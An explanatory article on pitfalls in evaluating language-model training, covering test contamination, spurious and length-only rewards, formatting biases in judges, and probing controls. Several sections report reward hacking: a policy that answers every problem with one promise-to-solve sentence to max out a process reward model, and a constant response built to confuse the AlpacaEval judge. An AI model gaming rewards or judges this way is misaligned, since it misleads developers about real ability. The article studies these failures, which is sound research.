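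DeepScaleR's gains persisted on both AIME exams, as did the gains on MATH-500 from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three training methods raised that model's MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points, in line with the recalculated 14.2 points for correct rewards in the study by Shao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning therefore improves this model's score more than a good prompt does, but by about half as much as the original papers suggested.

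The gains on AIME are harder to interpret. Oat-Zero-7B beat its starting model by 7.3 points on the 2024 exam but by only 0.1 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of overfitting to well-known tests. They describe the improvements from reinforcement learning as modest overall, but in their own tests Open Reasoner Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500 and from zero to 15.7% on the 2025 AIME. It also beat Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on five of six tests.

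Misreported scores don't always make the trained model look better. Of the 14 published scores that Tu and colleagues checked, 8 were higher than their own measurement and 6 were lower. Some of the gaps arise because the original papers counted success differently, for example by averaging over another number of attempts.

Tu and colleagues also point out that a model can seem better because it answers more often. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both answered, accuracy was 12.5% for the first model and 10.0% for the second. This change is worse for a developer who wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but it could look like an improvement if the test counts only the total number of correct answers.

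### Test questions in the training data

Good test conditions don't help if the model has already seen the questions. To check for this contamination, *Reasoning or Memorization?* prompted models with only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. One problem asks how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

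The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a collection of newer problems, used here in its May 2025 version.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
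| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model probably could not guess the exact wording of more than half of the MATH-500 problems. The drop to zero on newer tests supports the conclusion that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the older problems during its original training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This second comparison is less informative, because the Llama model correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete problems. Its instruction-trained version correctly answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a model can apparently get some answers without the full question.

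Tu and colleagues checked whether Qwen models might just be good at completing questions by repeating the test with SimpleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 12.5% of the endings and a Llama model reproduced 19.9%, so Qwen has no general advantage. Tu and colleagues caution that the method misses test questions that appear reworded in the training data.

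*Reasoning or Memorization?* built a generator of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation to see what rewards do without contamination. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to work out. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never pay out. The correct reward therefore gives partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

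r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

If the right answer is 100 and the model writes 99.5, the first penalty is 0.25 and the second is 0.0025, which leaves a reward of about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers reversed the reward, performance collapsed.

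They conclude that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination rather than from Qwen's strength in mathematics. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It tests long decimal arithmetic, where switching to a better style of solution may not help much. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was always 0 or 1. In the OLMo experiments, random rewards sometimes produced large gains on newly made word problems.

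*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results in this field to model–task alignment, or how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. A model that had memorised the test questions would be an extreme case of a good fit.

The contamination explanation is also partly compatible with Shao and colleagues' code explanation. When Qwen models completed shortened problems from memory, their solutions sometimes included valid Python code, although the models couldn't run it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that the original training data contained test problems with detailed solutions. If so, writing code may partly be a way of recalling those solutions.

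### Looking for remembered answers inside the model

If spurious rewards help a model recall stored answers, its internal workings should show signs of this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards.

The first sign was in the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a piece of text. During training on incorrect rewards, perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose on both.

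To locate the change, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked how many of the new correct answers this restored. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

They tested this by restoring the original weights in parts of the trained model. They call a question leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards.

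| Model | Leaked MATH-500 questions (%) | Leaked MinervaMath questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92 | 78 |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| Original | 78 | 50 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath, another mathematics test. On LiveMathBench, which is newer and probably uncontaminated, restoring layers made no difference.

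It is less clear that the gains come from memory. A question counts as leaked if the model improved on it for any reason, whether it recalled the answer, switched to Python or just wrote its answer more clearly. The original model also scored 78% on MATH-500 questions that it had supposedly got wrong, so it could already answer many of them some of the time. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on the MinervaMath questions, less than the original model did, so those layers don't produce the improvement by themselves.

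A more selective test roughly shows how much depends on this mechanism. The researchers trained a probe on layer 19 to recognise leaked questions, and weakened 50 neurons in that layer whenever the probe detected one. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. It still got the other 109 right. Those improvements may rely on memory stored elsewhere, or may not rely on memory at all.

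The probe flagged no questions from the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench, so the intervention never took place on these tests and the model's scores stayed the same. The researchers limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family, where a smaller model showed a similar pattern.

### A better teacher instead of AI feedback

A weak starting model can also exaggerate the benefits of alignment training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with language models in place of people. One model, the teacher, writes the example answers, and another, the critic, judges which of two answers is better.

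Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many projects used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. The feedback stage therefore added both a new kind of training and access to a better model. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained models to imitate GPT-4's answers directly.

Both training methods used the same set of user requests. For RLAIF, a model learned from the teacher's answers to 10% of the requests, then from the critic's preferences on the rest. For the comparison, a model learned from example answers to all the requests. A judge then compared the resulting models with an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

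With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from a GPT-4 or Claude critic could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But for every model trained, imitating the critic's answers worked at least as well. When the critic was also the teacher, feedback added little or nothing.

The test should have favoured feedback, because the critic was also the judge and used the same instructions in both roles. But a judge may score answers higher when they resemble its own, which would favour models trained to imitate it. Repeating the experiment with Claude doesn't rule this out, since Claude was then both teacher and judge.

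Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are typically better than 80% of the alternatives, and the student's are better than 40%. Feedback on the student's answers can only reinforce the best answers the student already produces, so imitating the teacher works better.

In another of their experiments, the choice of starting model affected the win rate far more than whose answers the critic compared. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after feedback on its own answers and 47.6% after feedback on answers from Mistral 7B, a much better model. Mistral won 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. This suggests that poor answers were not the main obstacle, because Llama should otherwise have gained more from Mistral's.

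*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) has since examined feedback from much weaker critics and argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback. If so, developers have even less reason to credit a gain to the critic's strength without checking the example answers.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, where earlier studies have found clear gains over imitation alone. People may not have the time or knowledge to write excellent answers, but they can often recognise them. They may also prefer longer, more detailed answers than they would write themselves, so their feedback can push a model beyond the examples it learned from.

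## Rewarding length or format alone

People who compare two answers often pick the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score length, and a language model trained on that reward model may then win comparisons largely by writing more. A random reward is a poor test of this because it removes the information about length along with everything else. A more direct control is to reward length alone. Shao and colleagues did the same with format in RLVR, using a reward that depended only on the format of the answer.

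Singhal and colleagues ran this control for RLHF, using versions of Llama-7B already trained to imitate example answers and three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and its preferences are synthetic because a language model was instructed to be unhelpful when writing the worse reply.

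For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train the language model with PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts. Models trained in this standard way won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Their average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

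### Comparing answers of equal length

Before replacing the reward, Singhal and colleagues checked how much of the increase in reward came from length. They sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. The average of these increases, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the non-length reward gain.

Suppose a model's answers are sorted into two bins, short and long. Before training, 80 of 100 answers are short and score 0, and 20 are long and score 1, so the average is 0.2. After training, 20 are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1, so the average is 0.9. The average rose by 0.7, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.1. The non-length share of the gain is therefore about 14%, and the rest comes from writing long answers more often.

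| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with a stronger drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is imprecise because training lengthened the answers so much that few bins contain many answers from both before and after. In the runs with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still small, at 15.1%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the output length limit before training and had little room to grow.

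These shares describe the reward model's scores, which may or may not track quality. They also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever comes with it. If longer answers contain more correct facts, the calculation counts the value of those facts as an effect of length.

### Training on length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and used this formula:

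reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, an answer of 117 tokens is 0.75 times the target length and earns a reward of 0.75. An answer of 195 tokens is too long by the same amount, so it also earns 0.75. The reward formula depends only on length, so 117 tokens of nonsense earn as much as 117 tokens of good advice. The drift penalty stayed in place.

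They added two comparisons. One repeated the training without the drift penalty. For the other, they skipped training and kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table shows how often each version beat the starting model and how long its answers were on average, in tokens.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
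| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On all three datasets, the length reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, and 500 prompts are too few to tell which is better. The judges compared each trained model only with the starting model, so the two could have similar win rates but be good at different questions.

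### More than extra words

The bottom rows of the table suggest that RLHF did more than make the answers longer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 from length training, but won only 48% of comparisons. On RLCD, the longest of eight was also longer than the answers from length training, but won 52% of comparisons, compared with 64% for length training. Stack was the only dataset where picking the longest answer worked nearly as well as training.

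The length reward lengthened the WebGPT answers by only 18 tokens on average, far short of the target. The learned reward model added 130 tokens, but its win rate was only 2 points higher. In another of the team's experiments, rescaling the learned rewards during training shortened the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128. Judges still preferred them to the standard model's answers 49% of the time, so the last hundred tokens seem to have made almost no difference to the judges' preferences.

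Length training may have changed more than length, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty is the reason. The easiest way to write more is to repeat oneself, but repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty. A model that has to write longer answers while keeping them plausible may end up making them more descriptive. This would explain why removing the penalty reduced the gain from length-only training from 14 points to 1 on RLCD, and from 6 to 3 on WebGPT. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference. Nobody tested the explanation directly, but if it is right, the length-only run uses more information than its reward contains, because the penalty adds the starting model's information about what a good answer looks like.

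Longer answers can also be better. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before standard training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups and gave no explanation. Afterwards, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why a magnet wouldn't work on the other options. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence before training and a paragraph afterwards, which ended by saying that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. A reward for length favours both changes, though only the first is clearly an improvement.

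The safer conclusion is that, on these datasets, training with the learned reward models achieved little that a crude rule and a drift penalty couldn't. This is a serious criticism of those reward models, but it doesn't show that the trained models improved only in length, and it may not apply to other goals. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and training on it did not lengthen the answers. The outputs did eventually start to look strange, so there are probably other shortcuts to a high harmlessness score.

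### From a slight skew to a strong bias

The preference data favour longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer matches the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
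| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after length-balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after length-balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the weakest skew and the strongest correlation, so the skew in the data can't be the whole explanation. To see what the reward models were learning, Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data, and it stayed near zero on most pairs. Where a reward model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including on the pairs it got badly wrong. Length is an easy pattern to learn, so a reward model that learns little else from the data will rely on it.

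To remove the pattern, the researchers balanced the data by length. For each size of length difference, they discarded pairs until the shorter answer was preferred as often as the longer one. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the correlation with length. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the language model trained on the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before this training, and beat the standard model in 57% of comparisons. Preference training can therefore improve a model without making its answers longer if the data contain something else to learn.

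Balancing can also overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which both length-balancing and a reward model with a separate output for length reduced overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The paper's own thesis is that removing one bias redirects training pressure towards others.

The judge is a third place where the bias can enter. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated judges may also favour long answers. If the reward model and the judge make the same mistake, training on it raises the score, and the test can't reveal the mistake.

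### Correcting a judge for length

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, rewards longer answers. It uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model itself to be more concise or more detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers should have stayed at 50%, but it was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

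Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It first fits this formula to the judge's decisions:

probability of a win = logistic(M + c × tanh(d / s) + I)

M is the model's general strength compared with the baseline, and I adjusts for the instruction's difficulty. The length term uses d, the difference in length between the two answers, and s, the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts only a little more than a large one. The coefficient c measures how strongly length goes with winning for this model, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. After fitting, the method sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

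Suppose M is −0.4, c is 0.8, I is zero and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, so the total is 0.21 and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model beats the baseline only because its answer is longer.

The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest drops in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF. One Mistral model tuned on preferences fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, which writes shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Length had raised the Mistral model's score, but it doesn't explain most of that score.

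The regression captures only the correlation between length and winning. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful content, the correction takes away credit it deserves. Dubois and colleagues showed that the correction can also give undeserved credit. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only the strongest ones whole, the regression attributed the resulting losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only a model's target length moved its corrected score between 23% and 29%.

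*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme case, a model that gives the same response to every instruction. It won 76.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the length correction, and 86.5% after it because the response was short. The response was designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Constant responses that only praised themselves won less than 1%. The result exposes a serious security flaw in the benchmark, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the judge rejected empty responses that didn't tamper with the judge's instructions.

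### Bold text, lists and emojis

Judges can also reward formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a particular kind of formatting, removed it, and asked judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. A judge that ignores formatting should pick the formatted version about half the time.

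| Judge or reward model | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |

The biases differ enough that no single correction would fit all four. People share some of these biases. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers were longer and had more bold text and lists, but people showed no preference for emojis or links. The evidence about people is weaker because, in ordinary votes, the better answer may also be the better formatted one.

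Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues took about 71,600 preference pairs, removed those with bold text or lists, and then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer wins. Adding roughly 500 pairs with bold text (0.7%) raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. Adding the same share of pairs with lists raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

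Language models trained on these rewards used more of the favoured formatting, and the effect was larger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. Even the reward model without the added pairs made Llama-3-8B use more bold text and lists. Changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, so training changes the format first.

The bias can be removed with little loss of accuracy. The researchers gave a reward model two outputs, trained one to follow the formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and kept the second. The model's preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. Its accuracy on a standard test fell from 98.3% to 97.2% on chat but rose from 85.1% to 89.7% on reasoning. Deleting every pair with formatting also removed the bias, but this discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy fell to 92.2% on chat and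 81.4% on reasoning.

Some shortcuts matter more for safety than bold text. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit a weakness. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs. Training on such a reward could teach a language model to sound confident even when it shouldn't.

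### The same reasoning in other words

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, which should make style less important. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, first tested this by having GPT-4o reword, lengthen or shorten the steps of finished solutions without changing the mathematics. These style changes moved the scores of two widely used process reward models, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family, by less than 0.1 in most cases.

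They then used such models as the only reward when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from the 2024 AIME. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

To find out what the language model had learned, they reworded its solutions to the 2025 exam. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the trained model's after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

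The researchers call the other 57% the content component, but almost none of the answers were right, so it can't be mostly good reasoning. It may be elaborate mathematics that doesn't help solve the problem. The 43% is also uncertain, because they don't report rewording the untrained model's solutions. If rewording lowers any solution's score a little, style accounts for less than 43%. In the earlier check, rewording lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that this effect is small, but that check used a larger Skywork model and different solutions.

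With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step, and then stop. This response received the maximum reward because the reward model penalizes mistakes and the sentence contains none. Training found it without anyone searching for an exploit. The same reward model had resisted a deliberate search for text that raises its scores, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that training won't exploit a reward model.

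### Accuracy of the reward model and quality of the policy

Greater reward model accuracy evidently doesn't always produce a better policy. On RLCD, the learned reward model was 80% accurate and the length rule 63.1%, yet the two resulting policies did equally well. On WebGPT, the accuracies were closer, at 61.5% and 55.7%, so the learned reward model's low accuracy could plausibly explain why it did no better than the length rule.

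Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance reward models, for example, ranged from 49% to 69% accuracy. In each task, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

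The evidence for a general rule is thin. The results were judged by three other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues also picked the best of many runs, and the most accurate reward model is only one of many candidates, so it would often lose by chance. They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but the rewards don't follow a consistent pattern. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best results gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

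*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the model scores them. Suppose one reward model always ranks two answers correctly but scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Another scores one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1, but ranks them correctly only three times out of four. On average, the first model scores the better answer 0.02 higher, while the second scores it 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 higher, 20 times as much.

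Reward variance is the average squared distance between the rewards of a policy's likely answers and their mean. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be poor for another.

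They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models on a common scale, using ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM does but gave scores that were closer together, so it was perfectly accurate with a variance of only 0.111. The language model learned more slowly from it than from reward models with variances between 0.314 and 0.630, whose accuracies on the policy's own answers were 59% to 66%. In the first two passes through the data, training on one of these imperfect models worked better than training directly on the true reward.

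After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy on standard pairs had a correlation of −0.51. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign means little. Accuracy matters more as training continues. Policies trained on the imperfect models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall as they exploited the models' errors. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and the large gains in its reward did not carry over to the true reward.

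A length rule fits this account well. It is often wrong, but it gives long and short answers clearly different scores, so a policy learns from it quickly and could match a more accurate reward model in a short run. This remains a guess, because nobody has measured the reward variance in Singhal's experiments.

Accuracy figures can also mislead because they come from a fixed set of answers, and training changes the answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared a reward model with a stronger one on text produced during RLHF. The weaker model agreed with the stronger one on 75.9% of pairs when the answers resembled its training data, but on 58.1% when they contained words that the data would not support in that context. Such answers became more common as RLHF went on.

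Gupta and Joshi describe a similar gap in RLVR between how accurate a grader is and how much it helps training. In one study, replacing a checker with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points to the trained model's score. In another, a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models but produced better policies.

### Length and style in newer preference data

Singhal's experiments used 2023 reward models with 7 billion parameters. Later measurements suggest that length now has less influence in some preference data, though it still has some.

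*PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers its reward model chose were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between reward and length was 0.31. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but there is still some bias toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length in human judgments, too small to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

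Training can still amplify a modest bias. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers from several iterative training methods grew to 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-corrected win rates stalled. Answers from the paper's own method stayed near 1,600 tokens and had the highest corrected win rate, so answers could improve in the same set-up without getting longer.

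Training can also make answers longer without a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training on rubrics, which are checklists that a judge applies to each answer. In one such study, 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include. Longer answers included more of these things, so the model's answers grew longer.

Adjusting for answer length can change which method seems to win. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared training on GPT-4o's preferences with training on labels from a simple rule based on model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored unexpectedly low on AlpacaEval. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, and the paper suggests that the benchmark's length correction probably lowered its score.

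*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated what users value across 105 models. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on an average prompt and 66% on the type of prompt that favours length. Models with higher benchmark scores also won more often, but this advantage shrank by about half after controlling for the responses' characteristics. Those characteristics included accuracy as well as style, so superficial features can't account for all of that reduction.

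## Probes and feature-finding methods on untrained networks

When researchers study what a network learned in training, an untrained copy with random weights serves as the control. If a method gives the same result on both networks, training can't be the reason for the result.

### What random layers keep

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. She trains a probe to predict from the model's activations at each word whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else, and it labels 97% of the words in new sentences correctly. The model may represent parts of speech, but the activations may also just identify each word, in which case the probe learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun.

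A layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights. Random weights scramble the input but usually don't destroy the information in it, so two different words still produce different lists of numbers. A probe with enough capacity and enough labelled examples can learn to extract that information from the lists.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained LSTMs with LSTMs that had random weights. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary. Their probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted either 45 part-of-speech tags or 1,327 finer categories, called supertags, that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the first layer. The last column shows the accuracy of giving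 each word its most common tag.

| Task | Share of labelled data used | Trained language model (%) | Random weights (%) | Most common tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 96.7 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | All | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

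With all the labelled data, the random network came within 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech. It also did better than guessing each word's most common tag, so the probe must have used information about neighbouring words. With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points and the random network did worse than guessing the most common tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words and their tags, which takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. Training apparently discarded some of the exact wording and kept more of the grammar.

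Training a network doesn't always improve a probe's score. Probes trained on all the labelled data scored about 92% on parts of speech when applied to LSTMs that had learned to reproduce their input from 63 million sentences, which was lower than their score on the random network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed randomising the labels instead of the network. For part-of-speech tagging, they first draw one of the 45 tags at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of a word then gets its random tag, whatever the sentence, so "run" might always have tag 17. Next, they train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and test it on new sentences. Finally, they subtract:

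selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe with high accuracy on both the random tags and the real task has enough capacity to have memorised the real task too.

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs.

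| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, did as well as the MLP on the real task and was much worse at memorising. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled its selectivity and reduced its accuracy very little. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity.

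On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% but had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it learned an arbitrary rule slightly better than the grammar. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe was more selective, at 6.6, but scored only 89.0%. MLPs with two hidden layers remained the most accurate on this task even after tuning for selectivity, so a researcher who accepts only simple probes may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

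Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when accuracy doesn't. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word representations and compared it with ELMo's second layer. A linear probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on the untrained LSTM (96.3%) as on ELMo (96.6%), but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained LSTM and 31.4 for ELMo. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there probably relied more on something ELMo had learned from context.

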